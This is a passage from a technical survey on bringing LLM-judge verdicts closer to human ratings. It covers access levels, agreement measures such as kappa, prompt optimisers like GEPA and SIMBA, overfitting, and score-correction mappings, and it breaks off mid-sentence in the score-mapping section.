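# Aligning language-model judges with human judgments without access to their weights: what prompting, score correction and training can achieve

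## LLM judges, human labels and levels of access

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict how a text continues, which enables it to follow written instructions. An LLM judge is an LLM used as a rater. Its prompt contains the item to assess, the instructions and usually a rubric, the set of criteria and score definitions that a human rater would also get. The judge may give a score (say, 4 out of 5 for the coherence of a summary), assign a label such as "faithful" or "unfaithful", or choose the better of two answers, sometimes with the option of a tie. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, trace the practice to two 2023 evaluation projects, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, and call it the dominant way of evaluating language models today.

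Language-model judges have spread into tasks such as evaluating search engines because human raters are expensive and slow, according to *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025). *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) shows how many verdicts a single study can need. It tested whether language models write sound code for predicting risks, such as the risk that a child comes to harm. Eleven models produced 9,240 responses, and each response needed a verdict on up to five measures. One of the two authors scored samples of 252 and 171 responses by hand to check the judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which scored the rest alone.

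An LLM judge often disagrees with the people it stands in for. In this literature, aligning a judge means bringing its verdicts closer to human judgments on a stated task, and does not imply that the model as a whole is safe.

Aligning a judge requires human judgments as a target. A labelled sample is a set of items that people have already rated, used to adapt the judge (some papers speak of anchors or calibration examples). Careful researchers fit the adaptation on one part of their human ratings and test it on the rest, since a rule can match the items it was fitted on by luck. Van den Burg's team typically fitted on 100 items and tested on 300, and repeated this with ten random splits. Judges are usually compared against inter-human agreement, which is how far raters agree with one another on the same items. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) warns, however, that pooling the raters'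 labels can make a judge look as good as a person when it is not.

### Levels of access

What a user can do about a poor judge depends on how much of the model the user can reach.

The narrowest level is black-box access, where the user can only send text to the judge and read its replies. The user can still rewrite the rubric, put demonstrations (human-rated examples) into the prompt, show a pair of answers in both orders, or ask the same question several times and average the replies. Without changing the prompt, the user can also convert the judge's output afterwards with a score mapping, a rule learned from a labelled sample. The linear mapping of van den Burg and colleagues needs no access to the judge beyond its replies.

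The next level adds token probabilities. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a model computes a probability for each candidate token before it prints one. Some vendors return these numbers, under the name "logprobs", for the chosen token and its top alternatives, as Dong (2025) explained in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* when Google introduced the feature on its cloud platform. Suppose a judge replies "4" after assigning a probability of 0.6 to 4, 0.3 to 3 and 0.1 to 5, which gives a weighted average of 3.8. Another answer that also received a "4" might average 4.3, so the probabilities can separate answers with the same printed score. They also show which verdicts were close. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, use the full spread of probabilities in a score mapping. They note that repeated replies to the same question can supply the spread instead, so a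 user with only text access can get a rough version by paying for more replies.

Many of the leading commercial models no longer offer this second level of access. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for token probabilities whenever the model reasons before it answers, and developers cannot turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the user J_Kvt asked why the probabilities were no longer returned and was told that Gemini 3 models intentionally leave them out. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which documents how to call Claude through OpenAI's software, lists the request for token probabilities as "Ignored". Methods that depend on these probabilities therefore suit older models, models that answer without reasoning, and models that users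 run themselves.

At the third level, a vendor trains the model for the customer. The customer uploads labelled examples and gets access to a private version of the model, but the vendor keeps the weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine the model's behaviour). Google Cloud says its supervised service for Gemini adjusts the weights to shrink the difference between the model's predictions and the labels, which for a judge are human verdicts. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning* covers a second service, which trains on examples that record which of two responses people preferred. The customer can therefore have the judge trained, but only with the methods and base models the vendor offers, and only for as long as the vendor offers them.

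OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new users on May 7, 2026, and on July 2 to organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. From January 6, 2027, nobody will be able to start a new fine-tuning job there. Existing tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base model, so a judge tuned on GPT-4.1 will stop working on January 14, 2027, when GPT-4.1 is retired.

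A user with the full weights can do everything described above, including reading token probabilities, and can also choose how to train the model. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes two main options for models such as Llama 3.1. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights and has the higher potential quality. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adjusts far fewer, costs less and needs less data. Fine-tuning with access to the weights produced specialist judges such as Prometheus and JudgeLM. The user can also inspect the model's internal states and keep the same version indefinitely. However, the strongest commercial models are not available with full weights.

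### Agreement on labels

Testing whether an adaptation has worked requires measuring agreement between the judge and human labels, and the choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical applications, lists nine common measures.

Accuracy is the simplest. It is the share of items on which the judge's label equals the human label (other names are exact match and raw agreement). What it misses is how much agreement a judge could get without looking at the items. Cohen's kappa tries to subtract that part:

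$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, or accuracy, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judge and the humans assigned labels independently, each at their usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means chance-level agreement.

In a hypothetical set of 100 answers, humans label 80 good and 20 poor. Judge A labels all 100 good. Judge B makes mistakes on both kinds of answer but can partly tell them apart.

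| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 80 good answers | 80 | 56 |
| Right on the 20 poor answers | 0 | 14 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| Expected chance agreement | 0.80 | 0.572 |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.30 |

Judge B labels 62 answers "good" (56 correctly, 6 incorrectly) and 38 "poor". Chance agreement is therefore 0.80 × 0.62 + 0.20 × 0.38 = 0.572, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.572) / (1 − 0.572), or about 0.30. Judge B has the higher kappa, but Judge A has the higher accuracy despite being useless for finding poor answers.

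In practice, a judge can agree with human labels almost every time and still have a kappa of zero. One of the five measures in Zhang and Coston's study was whether a response's explanation accurately described its own code. On a validation sample of 105 responses, the judge agreed with the author's labels 102 times, or 97%. Kappa was 0.000 because the judge had called every response faithful, missing all three inaccuracies that the author found. On another measure, how firmly a response claimed to have estimated the right thing, the judge matched the author on only 92 of the same 105 responses, but kappa was 0.756.

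Still, a kappa of zero here is weak evidence that the judge cannot spot inaccuracies. If it had caught one of the three inaccurate responses, kappa would have been about 0.49. In a separate set of 45 responses, which the researchers picked partly because they were hard to score, the same judge with the same rubric agreed with the human labels on 43, for a kappa of 0.646. The 105-item sample contained too few inaccurate responses to show whether the judge can spot them, so a user who cares about inaccuracies would have to collect more.

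*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) objects to kappa mainly because it depends on the mix of items. Suppose Judge B still gets 70% of good answers and 70% of poor answers right. Its kappa is 0.40 if half the answers are good, 0.30 if 80% are good, and 0.05 if 98% are good. The paper recommends balanced accuracy, the average of the two hit rates, which is 0.70 for Judge B in all three cases and 0.50 for Judge A. It also argues that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the true answer is known. That seems right for factual labels, such as whether a reply contains a false statement, but less convincing for the coherence of a summary, where the human label is one more opinion. Balanced accuracy also doesn't solve the problem of small samples, because a hit rate based on three inaccurate responses is still a rough estimate.

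Accuracy can be much higher than kappa on standard tests. Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges on 2,391 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, and accuracy exceeded kappa by about 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. The judge with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an accuracy of 84.9% and a kappa of 0.511. With two equally common labels, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70. Much of the gap between 0.70 and 0.511 probably arises because their accuracy figure leaves out the pairs that humans called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. Papers that report "85% agreement" may well have dropped the hardest cases in the same way.

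### Agreement on scores

Accuracy and ordinary kappa also ignore the order of the scores. On a scale of 1 to 5, they treat a 4 and a 1 as equally wrong when the human score is 5. For scores, researchers usually use measures that account for order or distance.

Rank correlation measures how similarly two raters order the same items, regardless of the scores they give. Kendall's version is the share of item pairs that the raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, while Spearman's version correlates the items' ranks. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the judge's score and the human score. The distance between score distributions compares how often the judge and the humans give each score, without matching scores item by item. Subasic and colleagues measure it with the earth mover's distance, the smallest average number of scale points by which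 the judge's scores would have to shift to match the human distribution. They prefer this to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure, because that divergence ignores how far the misplaced scores would have to move along the scale.

Four answers are enough to set these measures against one another. The three judges below are invented.

| | Humans | Judge C | Judge D | Judge E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
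| Answer 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Answer 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Answer 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Answer 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Accuracy | | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Mean absolute error | | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kendall rank correlation | | 1 | 0.33 | undefined |
| Earth mover's distance | | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All three judges have the same mean absolute error. Judge E ranks first on accuracy, even though it gives every answer a 3 and so doesn't order them at all. Such uniform scores are a danger in practice, because a correction can achieve a low mean absolute error by pulling every score towards the average, as Subasic and colleagues point out. Judge D ranks first on earth mover's distance because it uses the scores 1 to 4 once each, as the humans do, and the measure doesn't depend on which answer got which score. Judge C ranks first on rank correlation, which is unaffected by C's scores all being a point too high. That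 wouldn't matter to someone who wants to pick the best answer, but it would matter a lot to someone who publishes only answers that score 4 or more, because Answer 3 would wrongly pass.

### Scale errors, ranking errors and unstable verdicts

Judge C makes a scale error, which means that it puts the items in the right order but uses the scores differently from people. Subtracting one point from each of its scores removes the disagreement. Van den Burg and colleagues show a case from translation, where raters grade quality from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). The human grades were spread over the scale, while the language models' grades clustered near the top. The researchers suspect that these high grades come partly from how developers train models to respond.

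Judge D makes a ranking error: it scores Answer 1 above Answer 2 and Answer 3 above Answer 4, while people rank both pairs the other way. Stretching or shifting the scale cannot fix this, because it preserves the order of the scores. Real judges make many ranking errors. Across the five datasets and four main judges that Subasic and colleagues studied, the median Spearman correlation with human scores was 0.494 both before and after they corrected the scores. Most judges make both kinds of error, so a single agreement figure does not show which kind an adaptation has reduced.

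A separate problem is that a judge might score the same summary differently on repeated runs with the same prompt, giving it a 4, then a 2, then a 4. Averaging the scores helps because the variations partly cancel, but it doesn't correct a judge that always scores a point too high. Inconsistency also limits agreement with human labels. If two runs of a judge give opposite yes-or-no labels on 10% of items, their average accuracy cannot exceed 95%.

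Much of the instability depends on temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Norman and colleagues report from earlier studies that judges repeat their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1. OpenAI has withdrawn both the temperature setting and token probabilities for its reasoning models, so users of GPT-6 Astra cannot lower the temperature and have to ask repeatedly and average the answers.

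A judge that gives consistent verdicts can still be wrong. Two of the judges that Norman's team tested, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 for agreement with themselves across runs. But when the researchers showed each pair of answers in both orders, the share of wins for the answer in first place was 19 and 12.5 percentage points away from the even split that a neutral judge would produce. Repeating the question in the same order would not have revealed this bias.

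People who study judges disagree about what to do. Some would improve the prompt, because they think much of the disagreement with human raters comes from instructions that leave out what the raters had in mind. Others would correct the scores afterwards, because they think the judge already ranks answers roughly correctly and a small labelled sample is enough to convert its scores to the human scale. A third group would train the judge on human verdicts, because they think no prompt or conversion rule can capture some distinctions. A fourth would keep the human raters, because they think people will find a judge's mistakes, like the three inaccuracies among those 105 responses, only if they keep reading and labelling for themselves.

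## The case for improving the prompt

Supporters of this approach point out that human raters and LLM judges rarely get the same instructions. Raters are usually trained before their labels count, while a judge may get a two-sentence prompt. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such training for seven labelling tasks, including deciding whether an image matches a text. Before the real labelling began, ten professional annotators labelled about 50 items per task as a trial and asked about anything unclear, and the researchers revised the written guidelines to answer their questions. If a judge's prompt includes none of this guidance, some of its disagreement with the annotators will come from missing information.

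In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro judged answers from ChatInvent, an assistant that chemists at AstraZeneca use to design molecules. Five experts scored the same 30 answers. On completeness, the judge differed from the experts' majority vote on seven answers and was one step stricter each time. In four of those cases, it withheld full marks because a table lacked a column showing how similar each new molecule was to the original. In two of the four, an expert noted the same omission but still called the answer complete. The judge had applied the wording of the instructions, while the experts had considered whether the answer was useful. One more sentence in the prompt might have removed most of the disagreement.

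Changing the prompt also needs only black-box access, and the result is a text that people can read. Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, argue that this makes the judge easier to audit, which matters in medicine. If a rule in the prompt is wrong, a doctor can find it and delete it.

### Rubrics and generated evaluation steps

The prompt "Rate the coherence of this summary from 1 to 5" doesn't define the difference between a 3 and a 4, or specify whether a well-ordered summary with a false claim can still get a 5. The obvious remedy is a longer rubric that includes such details.

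G-Eval (Liu et al., 2023) was an early attempt to have the model write the missing detail. The user describes the task and defines the criterion, and the model writes a list of evaluation steps, such as identifying the main points of the article and checking whether the summary presents them in a logical order. The prompt for every summary then includes these same steps and asks the model for a score. The final score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. (GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so the researchers estimated them from 20 replies.) With GPT-4 as the judge, the Spearman correlation with human ratings of news summaries was 0.514, well above earlier automatic measures.

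The generated steps direct the judge to the same features each time. But the model wrote them without seeing any human ratings, so they describe the model's idea of coherence, which may differ from the raters'.

Adding detail to a judge's prompt by hand can make the judge better or worse. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, built judges that look for mistakes in the logs of AI agents, programs that plan a task and carry it out with tools. Each judge started with a general definition of one kind of mistake. The researchers added a description of the agent, one or two examples with human labels, and a template for the reply. On logs from a research agent, these additions raised the share of known logical errors that the judge caught from 57.9% to 83.6%, but on logs from a coding agent they lowered the share of tool-use errors caught from 70.8% to 55.5%. Rubric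 writers therefore need to test their wording against human labels, even when it looks sensible.

### Choosing demonstrations

A demonstration conveys a standard by example, which is useful when raters can recognise a good answer more easily than they can define one. Choosing which examples to show is hard.

Granqvist and colleagues used the simplest option in DSPy, an open-source toolkit for building and tuning prompts. This option adds demonstrations to the prompt without changing the instructions. The demonstrations came from a pool of 20 questions, and the final prompt contained eight. On the ten questions outside that pool, average agreement rose from 0.80 to 0.86, where an exact match counts as 1, a miss by one step as 0.5 and a miss by two steps as 0.

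That is weak evidence, because the judge gave 40 scores, four for each of the ten answers, and the gain amounts to five of them moving one step closer to the human vote. Another choice of ten questions could easily have produced a different result. The demonstrations also left most of the judge's strictness in place, as its disagreements about completeness fell only from seven to five.

A user can show the judge the examples that most resemble the item under review, rather than the same ones every time. An embedding model turns each item into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar items, and the program retrieves the closest matches from the labelled sample. Ke and colleagues tried this on their seven tasks, counting a label as correct if at least two of five human annotators had chosen it. Retrieved examples raised average accuracy from 59.9% to 67.6%. Accuracy rose most on sorting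 product images into 24 categories, from 40.2% to 54.6%, but fell from 88.4% to 87.2% on judging whether an image matched a text. In tests on quality scores, van den Burg and colleagues found that demonstrations had only a weak effect.

Another DSPy method, MIPRO, searches for instructions and examples together. According to DSPy, it drafts many possible instructions, tries combinations of instructions and examples on small batches, and uses the results to update a surrogate model, a lightweight statistical model that predicts which untried combinations are likely to work well. The joint search makes sense because an example that clarifies a vague rubric may be redundant when the rubric is precise.

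The closest possible demonstration is a human verdict on another answer to the same question. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) collected such verdicts on responses from AI assistants that handle private information. In each of 1,350 situations, annotators compared two responses, such as two drafts of an email. They marked whether each one leaked something sensitive or omitted something the task needed, and explained why.

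Tamber's team then took 30 of these situations, labelled the 60 responses carefully themselves, and tested four judges against their own labels.

| What the judge saw | Average kappa, leaks | Average kappa, omissions |
|---|---|---|
| No annotations | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Annotations of the other response | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Annotations of both responses | 0.59 | 0.47 |

The middle row is the fair test, because in the bottom row the judge could read, and partly copy, what people had written about the response it was judging. Even the middle row compares well with human performance, since the majority label of the original annotators had a kappa of 0.62 on leaks and 0.39 on omissions. These figures are rough because they come from 60 responses.

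The annotations also made the judges agree more with one another. On responses from 12 further model runs, average kappa between pairs of judges rose from 0.47 to 0.71 for leaks. Some of that increase may have occurred only because all the judges read the same comments.

This method requires someone to annotate at least one response to every question. That is feasible for a fixed test used to evaluate many models, because the annotations can be reused for each new model, but not for a chatbot whose users ask new questions every day.

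### Automatic prompt search

Writing a good prompt by hand means reading the judge's mistakes, guessing what the instructions didn't make clear, revising the instructions and checking the result. In 2025, Agrawal and colleagues introduced GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto), which uses a language model to do this repeatedly.

Suppose a company wants a judge to label replies to its customers as acceptable or unacceptable. Its rubric is "Mark a reply acceptable if it is accurate and polite." GEPA runs the judge on a batch of human-labelled replies (three by default) and finds that the judge mislabelled two.

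| Customer's message and the reply | Human label | Judge, original rubric | Judge, revised rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You charged me twice." The reply explains where to find the billing page. | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| "Please cancel my plan." The reply is "Done. You won't be charged again." | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Acceptable |
| "When will my refund arrive?" The reply gives a date. | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

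In the next step, reflection, a language model receives the rubric, the two errors and an explanation of each. This may be the same model that acts as the judge. The explanations might come from the raters' notes: "We could have reversed the charge ourselves" and "Short is fine if the job is done." The model then proposes a rewrite: "Mark a reply acceptable if it completes the request or gives a date by which the company will do so. Sending the customer to another page is not enough. Do not penalise short replies."

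GEPA tests the rewrite on the same three replies. The rewrite gets all three right, while the original got only one, so GEPA then tests it on a separate validation set. Most rewrites that fail on the small batch are not tested further, which saves money.

The validation set shows a problem with the new rubric. One customer asked where to find an invoice, and the reply correctly sent them to another page.

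| Validation item | Original rubric | Revised rubric | A third draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is my invoice? | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| My parcel is late | Wrong | Right | Right |
| You booked me twice | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| I can't log in | Right | Right | Right |

GEPA uses Pareto selection, which keeps any prompt that does best on at least one item unless another prompt does at least as well on every item and better on some. Here it keeps the revised rubric, which has the best total, and the original rubric, which alone gets the invoice question right. A simpler search would keep only the revised rubric. GEPA drops the third draft because the revised rubric matches or beats it on every item. The next round starts from one of the remaining prompts, with a better chance for those that lead on more items. That round might add an exception for customers who only asked where to find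 something.

The search can be expensive. DSPy's *GEPA in depth* estimates that a medium-sized run on 100 examples, for a program with two prompts to tune, takes about 12 rewrites and 12 to 36 calls to the reflecting model. Those calls often cost more than running the program being tuned, because users tend to choose a stronger model for reflection.

Ellis and colleagues used GEPA to improve the prompt of a judge that assessed speech-recognition errors in medical conversations. The judge had to classify the clinical impact of errors in transcripts of patients' speech as none, minimal or significant, based on how they would change a doctor's understanding. Turning "not painful, just a bit gritty" into "painful" counts as significant. Two ophthalmologists labelled 298 utterances separately, agreed on 79% of them (kappa 0.54), and then met to settle the rest. The researchers used 218 utterances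 to tune the prompt, 30 to choose among versions and 50 for the final test. They weighted the score towards the mistakes that mattered most, giving the judge 1.5 points for catching a significant error and deducting 1.2 for calling one harmless.

On the 50 test items, the tuned judge agreed with the settled labels 90% of the time, for a kappa of 0.816 (95% confidence interval 0.649 to 0.933). The doctors' first labels agreed with the settled labels 94% and 80% of the time. This is a good result for the judge, since the doctors had helped to settle those labels. The study shows that a prompted judge can do about as well as a specialist on this task, but not how much of the performance came from GEPA, because Ellis and colleagues give no score for the prompt before tuning.

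Jia and colleagues do give scores before and after. With GEPA's prompt, the judge caught 88.8% of the research agent's logical errors, compared with 83.6% with the hand-written prompt. It also caught 84.7% of the coding agent's tool-use errors, which the hand-written additions had made it worse at catching. The largest gain was in spotting poor plans, from 33.3% with the general definition to 76.2%, but the test logs contained only 14 such errors, so the judge caught about six more. Another LLM judge decided whether each error had been caught, and it was stricter than people. On one set of verdicts, it credited 78.6% and human reviewers credited 96.9%. A prompt that makes a judge flag problems more often will catch more errors but may also raise more false alarms, which the comparison doesn't measure.

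GEPA, like other search methods, optimises whatever score it is given. Jia's team used another optimiser, OpenEvolve, to make the judge of plans score more consistently. Its agreement with itself across runs rose from 0.628 to 0.814 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. The search rewarded low variation and did not use human labels, so the new prompt could have made the judge more repeatable without making its scores any closer to people's.

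### Learning from inconsistent verdicts

SIMBA, another optimiser from DSPy, looks for items on which the judge is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. It runs each item in a batch several times, using different prompts from a pool of candidates. It prefers the better prompts but gives the weaker ones a chance, as *Evaluating DSPy-Based Optimisation on AgentBench* explains. *Evaluating DSPy-Based Optimisation on AgentBench* (2025) describes the choice as a softmax over average scores:

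$$P(i) = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the average score of prompt $i$, and $T$ controls how strongly the search favours high scores. With DSPy's default of 0.2, a prompt that averages 0.8 would run 62% of the time if the only other prompt averaged 0.7.

SIMBA then takes the items with the most varied results and compares a good run with a bad one. For a judge, a good run matches the human label. Based on the comparison, SIMBA either writes a new rule for the prompt or adds the good run as a demonstration. By default, DSPy uses batches of 32 items, six new candidates per step and eight steps. MLflow, a platform for managing machine-learning projects, uses SIMBA as its default method for aligning judges with human feedback.

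The contrast makes it easier to work out what went wrong, because the item is the same in both runs. But when a model always fails on an item, there is little to learn from, as DeepEval's *SIMBA* acknowledges. This is a serious weakness for aligning judges, because consistent mistakes are the disagreements a user most wants to fix, as with the drug-discovery judge that kept deducting marks for a missing column. GEPA has an advantage here, since it can work from a single error and a human explanation.

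### Turning preferences and errors into written rules

Sometimes the labelled sample records only which of two answers people preferred, without scores or comments. Rubric synthesis is an attempt to infer the standard behind these choices and write it down. Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026) do this with about 20 pairs in *Towards Spec Learning*. A language model reads the pairs and proposes rules that might explain the choices. A program groups rules with similar meanings and removes duplicates. The remaining rules are then tested on pairs the model did not see, and the program ranks them by how often they apply and how often they predict the preference correctly. Finally, a language model combines the best rules into a specification of 150 to 300 words.

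Most of the study concerns using these specifications to write better answers, but one test used the rules for judging. The judge counted the rules each answer satisfied and chose the answer with the higher count. The table compares the same judge's results with and without the rules.

| Type of answer | Pairs tested | Correct without rules | Correct with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with or without inserted bugs | 300 | 98.0% | 98.7% |
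| Secure or vulnerable code | 300 | 45.0% | 66.7% |
| Therapists' responses | 300 | 92.0% | 96.0% |
| Answers on Stack Exchange | 300 | 74.0% | 69.0% |
| Factual answers (Truthy-DPO) | 44 | 77.3% | 72.7% |

Average accuracy rose from 77.3% to 80.6%, but secure code accounts for the entire gain. Without it, the average falls by about one point. Without the rules, the judge probably did not choose code for its security, and a short rule can add that criterion. On Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site where preferences come from users' votes, the rules made the judge worse. People may vote for an answer for many reasons, and counting rules gives a minor virtue the same weight as a decisive one.

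Ke and colleagues start from errors instead. When their system mislabels an item, it retrieves two similar items that it labelled correctly and asks a language model how the mislabelled item differs from them. The comparison helps show where a rule should stop applying, because an error on its own might suggest a rule that is too broad. The system merges overlapping rules and discards any that came from a single error. It also works out which of its component models contributed to each mistake and rewrites their prompts. If the new prompts don't improve results on the current batch, the system restores the old ones.

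With 200 training items and 1,000 test items per task, this method reached an average accuracy of 74.7%. The best competing optimiser reached 70.2% with the same set-up, in which three models label each item and a fourth decides between them. On the four text tasks, removing the rules lowered accuracy from 71.8% to 68.1%, and deriving them from errors without the similar correct cases lowered it to 69.5%. This is better evidence than the small studies of clinical and chemistry judges, but it comes from labelling tasks rather than scoring the quality of answers. The set-up also needs at least four model calls per item, and the extra models alone raised accuracy from 59.9% to 65.4% before any tuning.

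### Overfitting

The main objection to improving the prompt is that it can overfit to the labelled sample. The new prompt may reflect peculiarities of that sample, or compensate for one model's mistakes on it, and then do badly on new items.

In several of Ke's experiments, optimising the prompt made the judge worse. On the task of judging whether an image matches a text, the untuned prompt was right on 88.4% of test items. Four standard optimisers, each applied to a single model, used labels and computing time to produce prompts that scored only 83.6% to 86.5%. With 1,000 test items, the larger drops are unlikely to be due to chance.

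*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, September 2026) shows how overfitting can affect one judge but not another that uses the same prompt. The researchers needed a judge to score from 1 to 5 how faithfully a text expressed a set of facts. They labelled 540 texts and revised the prompt repeatedly while testing it on DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview. Once the prompt was final, they labelled another 108 texts and ran it on five judges: DeepSeek, Claude, Kimi and two settings of GPT-5.6 Sol.

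| Judge | Weighted kappa, 540 tuning texts | Weighted kappa, 108 new texts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 0.744 | 0.739 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 |

Only DeepSeek, the model on which the researchers had tuned the prompt, got much worse. Kochelka and colleagues suspect overfitting, which fits the pattern, because the other judges should also have done worse if the new texts had been harder. Still, 108 texts is a small sample for weighted kappa, which here penalises a disagreement by the square of its size. Scoring a text 1 when people give it a 5 counts sixteen times as much as missing by one point. DeepSeek's exact agreement fell less sharply, from 54.8% to 48.1%, a drop of about seven texts. A handful of extreme scores could explain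 much of the fall in kappa.

The study tested whether models are less faithful to facts that contradict what they have learned, and the choice of judge changed its conclusion. False facts lowered measured faithfulness by 0.049 points with Kimi as the judge and by 0.177 points, more than three times as much, with DeepSeek.

Supporters of prompt tuning can answer that these are reasons to test prompts properly, and they are largely right. Proper testing requires items that were not used to write the prompts or to choose between them. If a prompt's true accuracy is 80%, its measured accuracy on 30 validation items will typically be off by about 7 points, so the best score among a dozen candidates is probably partly due to luck. Ellis and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping 50 items for a final test.

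Readable rules also offer some protection against overfitting. The final prompt from the clinical study contains a rule about patients who fail to mention, in the transcript, whether they plan surgery on their other eye. A doctor can easily see that this rule came from calls after cataract operations and may be useless in a heart clinic. Nobody can inspect a trained model's weights in that way. But a person can remove only the rules that look suspicious, and a prompt may also overfit through wording that seems reasonable.

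### What a prompt cannot supply

A prompt can only convey a standard that a person or model can put into words. Krishnan and colleagues ran into this limit with a dataset of preferences about general helpfulness, which covers requests of every kind. When a model followed their written rules, an LLM judge preferred its answers to those of the same model without rules only 55% of the time. After training on 1,000 preferences, the model won 70% of the time. The comparison concerns writing answers, not judging them, but it suggests that the preferences contained information the rules had missed. It doesn't prove that this information can't be written down, since a longer specification, or a different one for each type of request, might do better.

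The raters may also have no common standard that could be written into the prompt. Granqvist's five experts all had the same definition of whether ChatInvent had stayed within its intended role, but one marked 1 of 30 answers as falling short and another marked 13. An optimiser can tune the judge towards the majority vote, but this will not resolve the experts' disagreement, because they would first have to discuss the definition.

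Finally, instructions cannot give a model an ability it lacks. Ellis and colleagues ran their finished clinical prompt on 11 models, and average kappa ranged from 0.790 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.138 for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the gap may exist because GEPA had tuned the prompt for Gemini, but a small model may also be unable to identify why a changed word matters to a doctor. In Ke's hardest task, picking out and classifying medical terms, the best method raised accuracy from 16.1% with the basic prompt to 35.9%, while the human annotators reached 82.8%.

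## The case for correcting the judge's scores afterwards

Supporters of score correction would leave an LLM judge and its prompt unchanged and use a mapping to correct its scores, just as the easiest fix for a thermometer that always reads two degrees high is to subtract two degrees.

Supporters of score correction can point to the unpredictable effects of rewriting a prompt, such as the added detail that helped Jia's team catch one agent's errors but hid another's. A score mapping doesn't change how the judge reads an item, and the user can always go back to the original scores. Fitting a mapping also takes almost no computing. When Subasic and colleagues compared 17 methods, a single calibration took less than 10 milliseconds on a laptop. If a vendor retires a model, the user can run its replacement on the same labelled sample and fit a new mapping. The user can also fit a separate mapping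 for each group of raters without running the judge again.

### From the judge's labels to human labels

The method of van den Burg and colleagues first one-hot encodes every label, turning it into a row of zeros with a single 1. If the possible labels are poor, fair and good, "fair" becomes (0, 1, 0). The judge's labels for the whole sample form a matrix $Z$, with one row per item and one column per possible label, and the human labels form a matrix $Y$ in the same way. The judge and the people can use different sets of labels, so a judge that uses four labels can stand in for people who use three.

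The method then looks for a matrix $W$ that converts $Z$ into something as close as possible to $Y$:

$$\widehat{W} = \arg\min_W \|ZW - Y\|_F^2 + \lambda \|W\|_F^2 = (Z^\top Z + \lambda I)^{-1} Z^\top Y$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix, and $I$ is the identity matrix. This is ridge regression, or ordinary least squares with a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, on large values in $W$. To correct a new verdict, the program takes the row of $\widehat{W}$ for the judge's label and picks the human label with the largest entry.

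One-hot encoding makes this simpler than it looks. Because each row of $Z$ contains a single 1, $Z^\top Z$ just counts how often the judge used each label, and $Z^\top Y$ counts how often each judge label occurred together with each human label. If $n_z$ is the number of items to which the judge gave label $z$, and $n_{zy}$ is the number of those that people labelled $y$, then

$$\widehat{W}_{zy} = \frac{n_{zy}}{n_z + \lambda}$$

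With $\lambda$ at 0.000001, the value van den Burg's team used, this is the share of items with judge label $z$ that people labelled $y$. All entries in a row have the same denominator, so the largest entry always belongs to the most common human label. The method therefore amounts to a lookup table that replaces each judge label with the label people most often gave to items with that judge label.

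The penalty matters only if the judge never used some label in the sample, in which case it keeps the formula from dividing by zero. The row for that label is then all zeros, so the program has no basis for choosing a replacement.

Suppose a judge and a group of raters label 100 replies to customers.

| Judge's label | People said poor | People said fair | People said good | Corrected label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
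| Good (60 replies) | 10 | 30 | 20 | Fair |
| Fair (30 replies) | 18 | 10 | 2 | Poor |
| Poor (10 replies) | 8 | 2 | 0 | Poor |

The uncorrected judge matches people on 20 + 10 + 8 = 38 replies. After the correction it matches them on 30 + 18 + 8 = 56. No rule that sees only the judge's label can do better on these replies, since it has to treat all 60 "good" replies alike, and at most 30 of those share a human label. In general, the expected accuracy of such a rule on new items cannot exceed

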